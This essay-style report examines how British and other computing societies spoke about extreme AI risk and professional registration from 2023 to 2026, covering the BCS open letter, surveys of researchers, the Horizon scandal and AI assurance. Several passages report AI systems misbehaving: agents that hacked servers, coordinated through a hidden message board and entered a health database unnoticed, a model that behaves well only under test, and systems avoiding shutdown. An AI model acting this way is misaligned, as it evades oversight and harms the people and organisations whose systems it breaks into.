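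The four-in-five figure is good evidence of demand for a BCS ethics certificate, but it isn't evidence that a certificate would change how members behave. Members may want training because they feel unprepared, or because a certificate would help them find work.

### Influence or selection

If a survey found that BCS members report dangerous systems more often than other developers do, BCS might have influenced them through its code, its training or contact with other members. Or people who already cared about safety might have been more likely to join, which could explain the difference even if BCS had not changed them.

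Selection alone can make an institute's members much more likely than non-members to report a danger, even if the institute has no effect on anyone. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 developers, 200 care strongly about safety. Sixty percent of those 200 would report a danger, compared with 20 percent of the rest. Half of the concerned developers join an institute, but only a tenth of the others do. The institute then has 180 members, of whom 76 (42 percent) would report a danger, compared with 204 (25 percent) of the 820 non-members.

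*Social Responsibility Attitudes Among Undergraduate Computer Science Students* compared 982 students who graduated from the Georgia Institute of Technology between 2017 and 2021, including 184 in computing. The computing students had weaker attitudes of social responsibility than students in other sciences and engineering. Their courses may have discouraged such attitudes, or computing may attract people who care less about social responsibility. The study surveyed each student only once, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

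BCS's surveys have a further weakness because they include no comparison group of non-members, and members choose whether to reply. Members who have recently argued with an employer about ethics have more reason to fill in a questionnaire on the subject, while those bound by a confidentiality agreement have less. The difference between the 19 percent of BCS members who faced a challenge and the 38 percent in Olson and colleagues' survey is not evidence about BCS, because the two surveys asked different questions of people in different countries.

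### A study that could separate them

An institute cannot force people to join, but it can randomly choose whom to invite. BCS could recruit several thousand British developers who are not members and offer a random half of them free membership for two years. Because the choice is random, the two halves should care about ethics equally at the start.

Researchers would then compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not, whether or not they joined, because comparing only the joiners with the rest would reintroduce selection bias. To estimate the effect of membership itself, they would divide the difference in conduct between the two halves by the difference in the share who joined.

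For example, suppose 40 percent of developers join with the offer and 5 percent join without it, a difference of 35 points. If 30 percent of the half given the offer later report a dangerous fault, compared with 26.5 percent of the other half, the difference in reporting is 3.5 points. Dividing 3.5 by 0.35 gives an effect of 10 points on the people whom the offer persuaded to join. To detect this reliably, the researchers would need about 2,600 developers in each half, or 5,200 in total, more than thirty times the sample of the 2018 experiment.

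The study should measure conduct as well as opinions. A year after the offer, researchers could hire the developers for a day to check a small AI system with a serious hidden fault, for a client who plainly wants a clean report. The researchers would record who finds the fault, who reports it and who leaves it out when the client objects. Participants would have to agree beforehand to realistic exercises without knowing the details.

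This test would still miss the hardest cases, since a developer who loses one day's client risks far less than an engineer who defies her employer. It would also provide no evidence about people who would have joined at full price, who may already behave as well as the code requires.

BCS could run a smaller trial at little cost using Ethical IT Professional, an online module it already offers members. It could require the module for a random half of new members in their first year and for the other half in their second, then compare the two groups at the end of the first year. Everyone in the trial would have chosen to join BCS, so any difference between the groups would have to come from the training or from chance.

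## What the societies have told the public about extreme AI risk, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the societies had to decide what to tell the public about extreme AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction, a global catastrophe or a permanent loss of human control. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and it had 100 million users within two months. In spring 2023 two groups of prominent people warned publicly about where such systems might lead.

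### The two warnings of 2023

The first warning came in late March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking laboratories to stop developing their most powerful AI systems for six months. More than 1,000 people signed it, according to The Japan Times (2023). They wanted companies to build such systems only "once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. The signatories include Elon Musk, the well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Bart Selman, who had co-chaired AAAI's 2009 panel.

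The second warning, on 30 May, was a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people working in AI had signed it, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

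The second warning, a sentence on extinction, was much easier to sign than the letter calling for a pause. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in fifty can still think it deserves as much attention as nuclear war, and signing did not commit any company to anything. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the sentence but had declined to sign the letter, according to Brewminate. A pause would have stopped his company's most important work, and no large laboratory agreed to one.

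### What BCS claimed

BCS started collecting signatures for a reply on 7 June, eight days after the second warning, and published the letter on 18 July with over 1,370 signatures. BCS said in its announcement that the letter was meant to counter "AI doom", and timed it to precede the AI safety summit that the British government was to host that autumn.

In its three-sentence letter, BCS said that "AI is not an existential threat to humanity" and would greatly improve life "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right". It argued that Britain could take the lead by setting professional and technical standards for AI jobs, backed by a code of conduct, international cooperation and properly funded regulation. BCS said "Coded in Britain" would then come to mean ethical, high-quality AI.

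The condition about critical decisions makes the letter more cautious, but it applies only to the second half of the sentence. If the sentence is read literally, BCS was telling the public that AI does not threaten humanity's existence, no matter what anyone decides, and that decisions affect only how much good it does. BCS may have meant the condition to cover both halves. That claim would be much more defensible, and signatories of the two warnings could have accepted most of it, since they also thought the danger depended on what companies and governments did.

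But the opening line of BCS's announcement left out the letter's condition, describing AI as "a transformational force for good not an existential threat to humanity". Its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, said the signatories believed AI "won't grow up like The Terminator", and that the letter showed the tech community did not expect "the nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords". Most people learned of the letter through headlines such as the BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good*, which also omitted the condition. ASCE had a similar problem in 2007, when its short press release on the New Orleans levees misled people more than the full report did.

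### Whose view it was

BCS had around 70,000 members in 2023, so the signatories would have made up less than 2 percent of the membership even if all of them had belonged to it. Anyone could sign, and the list in BCS's *The future of AI* includes a journalist who ran a think tank, a bank employee in Bangladesh and a professor of immersive art, as well as respected AI researchers such as Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh. At least ten of the named signatories held posts in BCS, including its chief executive and the chairs of its Council, its Influence Board and its specialist groups on AI and on ethics.

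People who disagreed with the letter could only decline to sign it. The other 68,600 or so members may have disagreed, agreed but not bothered to sign, or never heard of it. BCS could have asked all of them for their views on extinction before publishing a claim about it, and a few weeks later it did send its British members a questionnaire about ethics.

It is also uncertain how many signatories meant to endorse the first sentence. On the sign-up page, *Sign our open letter on the future of AI*, BCS told people that by signing they agreed that the UK could help lead international standards for responsible AI. The explanation did not mention existential threats. The BBC found signatories with different motives. Richard Carter, who had founded a cybersecurity company, thought the idea of an existential threat "too far-fetched". Hema Purohit, who led on digital health for BCS, gave the need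 for rules on testing and governance as a motive. Someone who shared her motive could have been worried about extinction, but BCS counted every signature towards its claim about what the tech community believed.

### The evidence BCS offered

The three-sentence letter has no room for evidence, so the case for it has to come from a companion paper, BCS's *Helping AI grow up without pressing 'pause'*, which the Fellows Technical Advisory Group produced earlier in 2023. The group mainly argued that a pause would fail because some companies, criminals and governments would ignore it and get ahead of those who obeyed. According to Penketh, Adam Leon Smith, who chaired the group, said at a BCS event that the main reason for opposing a pause was that "we didn't believe anyone would stop".

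He was right about that, but whether a pause would work is a separate question from whether the danger is real.

The group also argued that a pause would delay work on climate change and disease, but this argument relied on a misreading of the proposal. The paper first describes it correctly, as a pause in "more powerful" AI, but later treats it as a halt to all AI research and development. The Future of Life Institute's signatories had asked laboratories to stop only the development of their most powerful systems. Most of the AI then used in medicine and climate research was specialised and much smaller, so the pause would not have affected it.

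On the danger itself, the group argued that the technology was weak. It said that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, were trained on the relationships between words, not between meanings, and often got facts and basic maths wrong. In its view, they appeared to reason better than earlier systems only because people are quick to see human qualities in machines. The group called them "a distraction" from the goal of improving AI's reasoning. It expected them to connect to other tools and handle images and sound, but was not sure that rapid progress would continue. It thought the idea that "too powerful" AI would emerge within six months, "or even six years", was "somewhat misleading".

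The last forecast, for the six years from spring 2023, runs until spring 2029. The group was right about tools, images and sound but badly wrong about reasoning. By September 2026, AI's success on difficult mathematical problems had led eminent mathematicians to ask for a public declaration of emergency. AAAI's panel had made much the same mistake in 2009, when it based its reassurance partly on slow progress and set no time limit on it.

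Some of the group's evidence was thin even then. The group claimed that most experts worried about missing guard rails rather than AI being too powerful, but it cited no survey of experts. To support a point about the flaws of language models, it quoted output from one such model, GPT-3, a page after explaining that these models do not understand the text they generate.

The paper's biggest gap is that it does not discuss extinction or the loss of human control. Anyone arguing that AI is not an existential threat needs to explain why people would stay in charge of systems more capable than those of 2023. Parmar came closest to an explanation at the same BCS event, when he said that a person was still involved whatever the AI was doing, and "this is the one who switches off the computer". IEEE's committee had explained in 2016 why this might not be enough, since avoiding shutdown would help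 a capable system achieve almost any objective.

### What AI researchers thought

When BCS claimed to know what technologists believed, surveys of AI researchers were available for comparison. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts published answers from 738 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine learning conferences. The median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction, at 5 percent. Nearly half put it at 10 percent or more. Brewminate reports that 58 percent of 327 language processing specialists surveyed in May and June 2022 agreed that artificial general intelligence was "an important concern".

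Katja Grace and colleagues repeated the larger survey in late 2023, a few months after the BCS letter, and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In all, 2,778 researchers replied. The median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was again 5 percent, and between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put it at 10 percent or more. About two-thirds thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

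These surveys have serious weaknesses. Only about one in six of the researchers invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Knowing how to build a system does not make someone good at predicting what its successors will do, as the 2009 panel's experience showed. The surveys are evidence of what researchers believe, but fairly weak evidence of how dangerous AI is.

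But BCS had made a claim about what people in the field believe. The surveys support it in one respect, since most researchers, like BCS, expected AI to do more good than harm. They contradict it on whether AI is an existential threat. A passenger told that half the engineers gave an aircraft at least a one in ten chance of crashing would not describe it as no threat, even if most of the engineers thought it would probably land. The sentence on extinction is consistent with a 5 percent risk, while "AI is not an existential threat" is true only if the risk is negligible.

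Later that year, in a paper for the summit, the British government described the risk more accurately. It wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI, and added that many experts thought it highly unlikely. It also explained that, for this to happen, AI systems would need to outpace the measures against them, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. Readers would know what to watch for, whether or not they were reassured.

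### The best defence of BCS

BCS had good reasons to worry about the effects of alarm. At the event Penketh describes, Leon Smith pointed to the Netherlands, where an algorithm in the childcare benefits system had, by his account, led to over a thousand children going into foster care. He wanted people to focus on the harm AI could already cause rather than on what it might do after the next invention. Ministers have limited time, and in 2023 they could have spent it all on superintelligence and neglected problems such as benefit claims.

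BCS's practical proposals were also sensible. It wanted companies to give independent auditors access to their AI systems and processes, and to warn people clearly and get their informed consent before using AI on them. The group noted that there was not yet any accredited certification scheme or auditor for AI, and that the technical standards they would need were at least a year away. Outside audits would help against extreme risks as well as ordinary ones, so people who disagreed with the letter's first sentence could have supported most of the programme.

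The first sentence of the BCS letter was also reasonable as a claim about the systems available in July 2023, since ChatGPT could not have taken control of much. If BCS had written that current AI is not an existential threat and that experts disagree about future systems, the letter would have been accurate and still fairly reassuring.

Hadrien Pouget, an AI policy researcher on the panel at the same event, raised the best objection to BCS's approach. He said that learning which practices are good enough may take trial and error, and that people may not know about large-scale harms until the trials are over. He wondered whether there should be extra caution beyond the rules for each application. BCS favoured regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and *AI Regulation*, its later paper with the National Engineering Policy Centre, included learning from failure among its recommendations.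 Engineers have made most things safe this way, but the method depends on people surviving the failures.

### What the other societies published

Other societies made statements in the same months. In April 2023, 19 current, past and incoming presidents of AAAI signed an open letter offering "a balanced perspective". On 27 June, ACM's technology policy committees issued principles for generative AI, which ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* (2023) summarises. IEEE adopted a position, *Ethical Considerations of Autonomous Intelligent Systems (AIS)* (2023), in April. Its standards arm, IEEE SA (2023), followed with a communiqué in June, and its American branch, IEEE-USA, published *EFFECTIVE GOVERNANCE OF ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE* (2023) in November.

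| Statement | Extreme risk | Other risks | Request to members |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCS, July | Denied | None named | None |
| AAAI presidents, April | Not mentioned, apart from "longer-term effects" | Errors, bias, privacy, misuse, jobs | Expand work on safety, reward it and give it space at conferences |
| ACM SIGAI's summary of ACM's principles, June | "Catastrophic harm" possible | Disinformation, deception, bias, privacy, security, jobs | Take "great care" at every stage, from research to use |
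| IEEE, April | Not mentioned | General "negative consequences" | Follow the existing code, including the duty to disclose danger |
| IEEE SA, June | Not mentioned | Democracy, social cohesion, children's mental health, misinformation | Accept a share of responsibility, with governments and industry |
| IEEE-USA, November | Not mentioned, apart from "loss of life" | Inaccuracy, bias, critical failures | None; it addressed the US government |

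ACM came closest to the two warnings. Its committees wrote that generative AI might cause catastrophic harm and that existing ways of avoiding such harm "likely will not suffice". They were telling the public that the profession did not have the problem under control, much as ACM's Council had done in 1984 about computer failures. They did not describe the catastrophe or estimate its likelihood.

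That summer ACM also published a TechBrief, a short paper for policymakers, on the rush to sell generative AI. One of its lead authors, an ethics professor at Queen Mary University of London, called for "swift and global policy action", according to insideBIGDATA's *What Does the Commercialization of Generative AI Mean for Society?* (2023). He wanted governments to regulate the large underlying models as well as the products built on them, while BCS was telling the same governments to regulate only the uses.

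In October, ACM's American committee issued a statement on a different subject, software that claims to detect AI-generated text. According to ACM, the statement offered technical expertise in response to "the moral panic" over generative AI. It told schools and other institutions that the detectors did not work reliably and that they should hold off using them. The committee was responding to the panic by warning people against a false reassurance.

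IEEE was the only one of these societies to remind members of their duty to disclose dangers to the public, and it quoted most of the clause from its code. But it did not say whom members should tell about a dangerous AI system, which is what they would most need to know. It ended by predicting that ethical development would "enhance trust in these technologies".

Two months later, IEEE's standards arm was less reassuring. It expressed "deep concern" that current AI was "far from mature and trustworthy", and worried that flawed systems would become part of daily life before the safeguards were ready. Among those safeguards it mentioned P7009, the standard for systems that fail safely, which was still in development more than five years after IEEE began work on it. Neither statement repeated the advice in IEEE's 2016 draft on shutting down advanced systems and protecting researchers who speak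 out.

IEEE-USA asked the government to find ways of identifying features of AI systems that could make current tests mislead officials or the public about the risk. A model that behaves well only when it is under test, like the one the engineer found in the earlier example, has such a feature. IEEE-USA also asked the government to "calibrate" public trust, meaning to help people develop an appropriate level of trust by telling them how well AI systems work, whether they are safe and how anyone has checked. An institute that followed the same advice would sometimes have to make the public more worried.

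AAAI's presidents asked the most of their own members, but nothing that would put anyone's job at risk. They wanted researchers to do more work on safety and ethics, and the society to celebrate that work. They also wanted governments to pay for research on large models and companies to give universities access to them. Both measures would help outsiders check companies' claims. They would also be welcome to AI professors, who made up most of the signatories. Other signatories worked for IBM, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase.

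Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, the chairs of the 2009 panel, were among the 19 who signed the AAAI letter. Selman had also signed the call for a pause, which cited "profound risks to society and humanity". His signature on the milder AAAI letter therefore reveals little about how worried he was, and the same may be true of other signatories. Letters that many people can sign tend to leave out whatever they disagree about, which in this case was probably extreme risk.

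### Who speaks in these statements

Three of these six statements carried a disclaimer. AAAI's presidents wrote that the views were theirs and not necessarily their institutions'. IEEE SA attributed its communiqué to a group of expert members and warned that it might not reflect the views of IEEE. IEEE-USA did the same, although its AI policy committee describes its position statements as reflecting "a consensus viewpoint of IEEE's U.S. membership". IEEE had nearly 150,000 American members at the time, and a committee of volunteers can't know what most of them think about AI without asking them.

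BCS was less careful. On its sign-up page it wrote of uniting "the professional community of technologists", and Parmar presented the result as the view of the tech community. The disclaimers are accurate, though few journalists repeat them. One sentence giving the number of members who had not signed would have made BCS's letter much more honest.

### The letter to the Royal Society

On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians among the Fellows and Foreign Members of the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, wrote to its president, Sir Paul Nurse, asking the society to sound an alarm about AI. The society elects Fellows for their scientific achievements and has no power over people who build AI. The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* opens with the signatories' "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and what it means for humanity and civilisation. The organisers invited other mathematicians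 to sign, and by the next day almost 200 researchers had signed, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026).

According to Коваленко (2026), in *МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of the British report, mathematicians asked the Society to publicly recognise the situation as an emergency and to use its authority to take that assessment to the government and the media. They cited recent AI successes on difficult mathematical problems, including a result from an OpenAI model.

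Ben Green, a mathematician at Oxford, explained the reasoning in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026), a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog. He had noticed that people often dismiss warnings about AI as hype from the companies that sell it, or as an attempt to protect their interests. He argued that mathematicians could see the speed of progress for themselves and should make the point "loudly". The signatories told Nurse that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies. Tao supported the letter but could not be an original signatory because he had worked with the AI industry.

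This rule addresses the weakness of the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction risk, whose signatories included the heads of AI companies. Its drawback is that the people who know most about the newest systems usually work for or with those companies.

The mathematicians had strong evidence about how capable AI systems are and how quickly they are improving. They can judge better than almost anyone whether a system has solved a hard problem in their field, and many had seen it happen much sooner than they expected. This is weaker evidence that people will lose control of AI systems, which depends on how the systems behave, who uses them and what safeguards work. Their evidence therefore supports declaring an emergency over the pace of development better than it supports forecasting extinction.

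In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), published a month later, Timothy Gowers, another leading mathematician, wrote that he had until recently worried more about climate change than about AI. He had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, had announced that he was giving up mathematical research straight after winning the Fields Medal. Gowers wrote that he was not an expert and did not share Tsimerman's level of concern, but had joined because he did not know how worried he ought to be.

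Gowers also calculated that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, or one-thousandth of the world's population. This assumes that their work would make that much difference, which nobody can show. But with so many lives at stake, a society can't dismiss extreme risk just by establishing that it is unlikely.

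The Royal Society had been cautious in 2023. Around the time of the government's summit, it described the risks in the news as ones that "may, or may not, emerge", while acknowledging that some of its own Fellows had warned of existential risk (Royal Society, 2023). After the summit it joined the academies for medicine, engineering and the humanities in a statement that people should address both the immediate effects of AI and the longer-term concerns about existential risk (Academy of Medical Sciences, *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*). The 42 mathematicians were asking the Society to go further and declare an emergency.

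A declaration would oblige nobody to do anything. It would matter only by influencing ministers and journalists, so its value depends on whether it is true and whether they believe it. The Society would be risking its reputation, because if it declared an emergency and nothing terrible happened, people would pay less attention the next time. Reassurance carries the same risk, and BCS had already taken it.

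### BCS after the summer of 2026

Events in 2026 gave BCS a reason to revisit its letter. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. O'Sullivan reports that about 1,200 agents had begun to communicate on their own through a secret message board they had built in a shared file store, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. On 24 September the Australian government revealed that OpenAI agents had also got into a national repository of healthcare data in June. OpenAI said it had not discovered this until August.

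The Australian case is a direct problem for Parmar's argument that a person can always switch off the computer, because people don't switch off a system for doing something they haven't noticed. These incidents were failures of supervision of the kind that BCS had treated as science fiction in 2023. They were still far from threatening human existence, and the companies and governments involved remained in control of everything important.

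Emma Logan, BCS's deputy president, spoke about the incidents in Edinburgh on the day of the Australian announcement. Her tone was quite different from 2023, when Parmar described AI as "a trusted co-pilot". She wanted professionals to have the judgement to question what an AI system produces rather than simply trust it. She said that society learns, "sometimes painfully", what happens when experts are untested or unaccountable, and that professionalism includes challenging things "even if doing so is awkward".

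Logan's remedy in 2026 was similar to Parmar's in 2023. Parmar had called for licensed professionals, and Logan called for standards, certification and independent scrutiny so that the public could have confidence in AI. O'Sullivan's report does not quote her on whether AI might be an existential threat.

### Whether the reassurance worked

In the short run, BCS got what it wanted. The BBC and the American magazine Fortune covered the letter, and Fortune's headline, *A.I. experts downplay 'nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords'* (Taylor, 2023), repeated Parmar's phrase. Readers who knew only the warnings learned that more than a thousand people with technical jobs disagreed.

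On 17 September 2026, the day after the mathematicians wrote to Nurse, King Charles met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland and told them that humanity was "anxiously" seeking reassurance about its future, according to IBTimes UK's *King Charles Meets AI Leaders* (2026). One remark by a king doesn't measure public opinion, but it shows that he thought people wanted to hear from AI leaders, some of whom had themselves been warning about the technology for three years.

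Even a good poll could not isolate the effect of the BCS letter, because the public has since heard from company heads, resigning researchers and governments, and has used AI systems. To measure the effect, researchers would have had to show the letter to a random half of a sample in 2023, compare how worried the two halves were, and ask both halves after the incidents of 2026 how much they trusted BCS. People who remember an institute telling them there was no threat may be less willing to believe it when it says a certified system is safe.

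BCS could fix some of this with little effort. It had planned to close the letter to signatures on 30 July 2023, but its website still invited people to sign in July 2026. It could close the page and publish a new text whose first sentence says that both AI's benefits and humanity's safety depend on getting the critical decisions right. It could then ask its members whether they agree, and publish the number who do not.

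## Chartered status and registration as an answer to public distrust, 2019 to 2026

In its 2023 open letter, BCS tried to reassure the public about AI. It has also long argued that people would have better reason to trust computer systems if the professionals behind them were on a public register and held to a code of conduct. Its main example of what can go wrong is the Post Office's Horizon system.

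### Horizon and computer evidence

In 1999 the Post Office introduced Horizon, software supplied by Fujitsu. It sometimes showed a shortfall when no money was missing, and the Post Office blamed the subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran its branches. Between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office and other prosecutors wrongfully charged more than 900 of them, according to BCS (2025). Some went to prison. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and in April 2021 the Court of Appeal cleared 39 people in a single ruling.

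English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. A subpostmaster therefore had to find a fault in Horizon, a system she could not inspect. In a later submission on computer evidence, BCS pointed out that Horizon had over 3.5 million lines of code and that prosecutors often withheld documents such as logs of known errors until a court compelled disclosure.

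BCS called for an end to this presumption a month after the appeal ruling, according to Wired-Gov's *'Computer always right' law must be revisited* (2021). In January 2024 Sam De Silva, who chaired its law group, proposed that organisations relying on computer evidence should have to prove the system is reliable. That requirement would probably have helped the subpostmasters more than any register, because the Post Office would have had to account for Horizon's known errors before it could secure a conviction. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the question in 2025.

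### A chartered expert witness

Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who helped build Horizon, gave expert evidence for the Post Office. According to Engprax (2024), a Scottish software auditing firm, a court transcript records him saying he was a Chartered Engineer, a Chartered IT Professional and a member of BCS. A barrister who reviewed the prosecutions for the Post Office wrote that Jenkins had to cite his credentials for the court to accept him as an expert.

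One of Jenkins's statements concerned Seema Misra, a subpostmaster who went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. He agreed at the public inquiry that it gave only a "partial picture", the Law Gazette reported. He said that the Post Office had asked him about a limited number of issues, that he did not think the other bugs he knew of had affected Misra's branch, and that he had not realised he should disclose them. He also told the inquiry he had thought Fujitsu fixed Horizon's bugs quickly, according to the BBC's *What we learned from IT expert at Post Office inquiry*.

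An expert witness owes a duty to the court, whoever is paying, and must disclose facts that could undermine his opinion. The present BCS code has a similar rule against withholding information. Only a disciplinary hearing could have settled whether Jenkins broke BCS's rules. He resigned his membership in 2024 after being warned that he could face disciplinary action, according to Engprax, and by that November nobody else involved in the scandal was on record as having lost a professional status under such a threat.

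Engprax has its own interests. It credits its own campaign with bringing about the resignation, and its chief executive, Junade Ali, is a Fellow of a different engineering institution. But its main evidence is a court record, which anyone could check.

In January 2024, while police were investigating two former Fujitsu witnesses, BCS promised "appropriate action" under its code once the inquiry and the criminal cases had finished. Later that year, according to Business Biscuit's *Strike off unethical tech bosses, professional body urges next government*, it would revoke the chartered status of any member found in breach of the code when the inquiry ended.

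BCS had a good reason to wait, since a hearing might have interfered with a criminal trial. But the delay also gave members time to leave. Under BCS's bye-laws, a member who resigns during an investigation remains a member until it ends, but the rule doesn't apply if BCS hasn't yet opened one. The tribunal that hears cases against British doctors can suspend them during an investigation. BCS could adopt a similar rule, suspending a chartered title until the courts have finished.

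Lawyers have a more formal disciplinary system. In June 2026 the Post Office's former general counsel, who had led its court case against the subpostmasters and failed to appear at the inquiry, faced referral to a disciplinary council, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* (2026).

Sharron Gunn, BCS's chief executive, said in July 2025 that "there will be another Horizon tragedy" unless everyone responsible for technology, including chief executives and boards, answers to professional standards "with real clout". She also blamed the law on computer evidence, poor training for expert witnesses and a weak culture of whistleblowing.

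Horizon is an awkward example for BCS because Jenkins already held the kind of title that BCS wants more people to hold. The title may have made his incomplete evidence more convincing. In a 2023 poll of 1,989 British adults commissioned by Engprax, people were more likely to trust a Chartered Engineer than any of 15 other kinds of software engineer, including those with doctorates.

BCS could fairly reply that one chartered witness could not make up for all the managers, lawyers and developers who were not bound by a code of conduct. It could add that a title would mean more if employers required it and people feared losing it. Penalties are therefore the important part of registration, and in this case they were slow. Jenkins could cite his titles in court as soon as he had them, but he was not threatened with discipline until about 14 years after Misra's conviction.

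Ali wrote on HackerNoon that when he pressed BCS about its responsibilities, it told him that it "is not a regulatory body". He replied that BCS can award the title of Chartered Engineer, which the government lists among the regulated professions. Both have a point, because BCS controls its titles but does not regulate the work itself. A juror who hears the word "chartered" is unlikely to know this.

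### Becoming and staying a Chartered IT Professional

Someone who wants the title of Chartered IT Professional (CITP) goes through roughly four steps.

1. Gain senior experience. BCS uses the Skills Framework for the Information Age, an international scale with seven levels of responsibility. Candidates should be working at about the fifth, where a person needs little supervision, answers for results and advises others.

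2. Pass an assessment. The candidate describes her work in writing, and experienced practitioners review the evidence and question her about it. They can turn her down.

3. Accept the code of conduct. She has already done this by joining BCS, but she now has a title to lose as well as her membership.

4. Keep up to date. She has to continue her training and stay a member in good standing.

BCS says its CITP standard "now recognises AI expertise" and confirms that the holder can build and work with AI "safely, ethically and competently". This is a stronger claim than BCS makes for the title in general. BCS does not mention a separate test of safety in its description, so the claim appears to rest on the same review of evidence and questioning.

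A good assessor can learn a lot about safety by questioning candidates. She could ask a candidate who had installed a diagnostic system in a hospital how he tested it on patients unlike those in the training data, and what result would have made him stop the launch. She would probably notice if he had never thought about it. Many of the AI tools that developers rushed out during the pandemic failed for equally basic reasons.

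The assessor would learn less about how candidates behave under pressure, because they choose their own examples and can prepare their answers. BCS could ask candidates for evidence of a time they advised against a release or reported a fault, and for the name of someone who was there. The title also cannot show that its holder knows how to control the most advanced models, so it could create the kind of false assurance that ACM feared from software licences in 1999.

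### The YouGov poll

BCS paid the polling company YouGov to survey 2,202 adults online on 6 and 7 August for its September 2025 report, *Trustworthy Technology*. YouGov weighted the answers to represent UK adults.

A narrow majority already trusted IT professionals to act in the public's interest on major systems, 6 percent a great deal and 46 percent a fair amount, while 37 percent had little or no trust in them. Many had reason to be wary, since 60 percent had experienced a major system outage, 45 percent a wrong or delayed service because of IT problems, and 43 percent a data breach or privacy concern.

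BCS's headline results were about registration:

- 85 percent agreed that IT professionals working on systems that affect the public should have to join a public register and follow an independent code, "like doctors or lawyers".
- 82 percent agreed that people in high-impact AI jobs should have to hold chartered or registered status.
- 75 percent said they would trust an IT professional more if he or she were on such a register and held to a code. This includes 21 percent who would trust the person "a lot more".

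BCS calls the poll result "irrefutable public support" for registration in the public sector. The poll is good evidence that people like the idea when someone describes it to them, but the questions made it easy to agree. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads them, and respondents did not have to weigh registration against drawbacks such as higher prices or fewer applicants for public-sector jobs. The first question also combined a register with a code, so someone who wanted only the code would probably have said yes.

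The comparison with doctors is the most serious problem, because removal from BCS's register does not by itself stop anyone from working, and some of the 85 percent presumably wanted a register that could stop a dangerous person. Alastair Revell, a former president of BCS, made a similar comparison when he said that IT professionals on critical systems should have to register as surgeons, accountants and architects do. Of these three, only surgeons must register to do the work itself. Anyone in Britain may call themselves an accountant, though company auditors must register, and the law restricts who may use the title of architect but not who may design buildings.

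BCS has also worded the 82 percent result in two ways. In its report, respondents agreed that people in high-impact AI jobs should hold chartered or registered status. On its website, they agreed that these people should be registered "and held to independent standards of competence and ethics". The Engineering Council's *AI professionals should be professionally registered reveals new BCS report* (2025) repeated the website's version. The difference matters because a person could care a lot about independent standards and little about who holds a title. The BCS report did not print the full questions, which would have shown what respondents were asked.

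Respondents agreed much less about who should be in charge. Half chose an independent professional body, with BCS given as the example in the question, but 46 percent chose the government, 42 percent employers and 41 percent a dedicated regulator for digital technology or AI. On average, respondents chose nearly three answers. An advocate of a state regulator could therefore cite the same poll, and BCS's report contains no evidence that respondents preferred its voluntary register to a statutory one.

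BCS also has a commercial interest in the results. It cites them on its website under the heading that registrations are "valued by the public", on a page that invites people to build an AI career through its courses and membership. YouGov is reputable and there is no reason to doubt its figures. YouGov could have tested BCS's interpretation of them by telling a random half of the sample that a person removed from the register could keep working, and comparing the answers.

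BCS wants registration to hold people to account and to reassure the public. In the Horizon cases, a chartered title could impress a court even if nobody had checked the holder's conduct, so a register could easily reassure the public without holding its members to account.

### The government's roadmap for AI assurance

The government was more interested in the people who check AI systems than in those who build them. AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating how far an AI system can be trusted. It includes audits, assessments of a system's likely effects, and adversarial testing, or red teaming. *Going pro?* (2025), a joint paper by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, had examined how this work might become a profession. According to Computer Weekly, the paper argued that relying on market incentives instead of formal regulation would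 require shared definitions and practices.

On 3 September 2025 the ministry responsible for technology, known as DSIT, set out its plans for the field in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. DSIT counted 524 companies in the British AI assurance market and valued it at about £1.01 billion in 2024. It thought the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to using AI. Firms that check other companies' systems made up only a small part of the market.

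The department planned a consortium to make assurance a profession, a framework of skills, guidance on what information assurers need, and a fund for new methods. Getting assurers the information they need is probably the hardest of these problems. The law firm Burges Salmon noted in its summary that, without clear guidance, companies may withhold information to be safe. ICAEW, the accountants' institute, welcomed the department's attention to assurers' independence, competence and ethics, which it compared with its own code.

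BCS was pleased with the roadmap and wrote that BCS's own recommendations "feature throughout". The minister's foreword was mostly about growth. She wanted assurance to increase confidence in AI so that firms would invest in it. Assurance can do that honestly, by finding faults that companies then fix. But if the government values the assurance industry for raising confidence, the industry will be under some pressure to avoid reports that lower it.

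### The consortium

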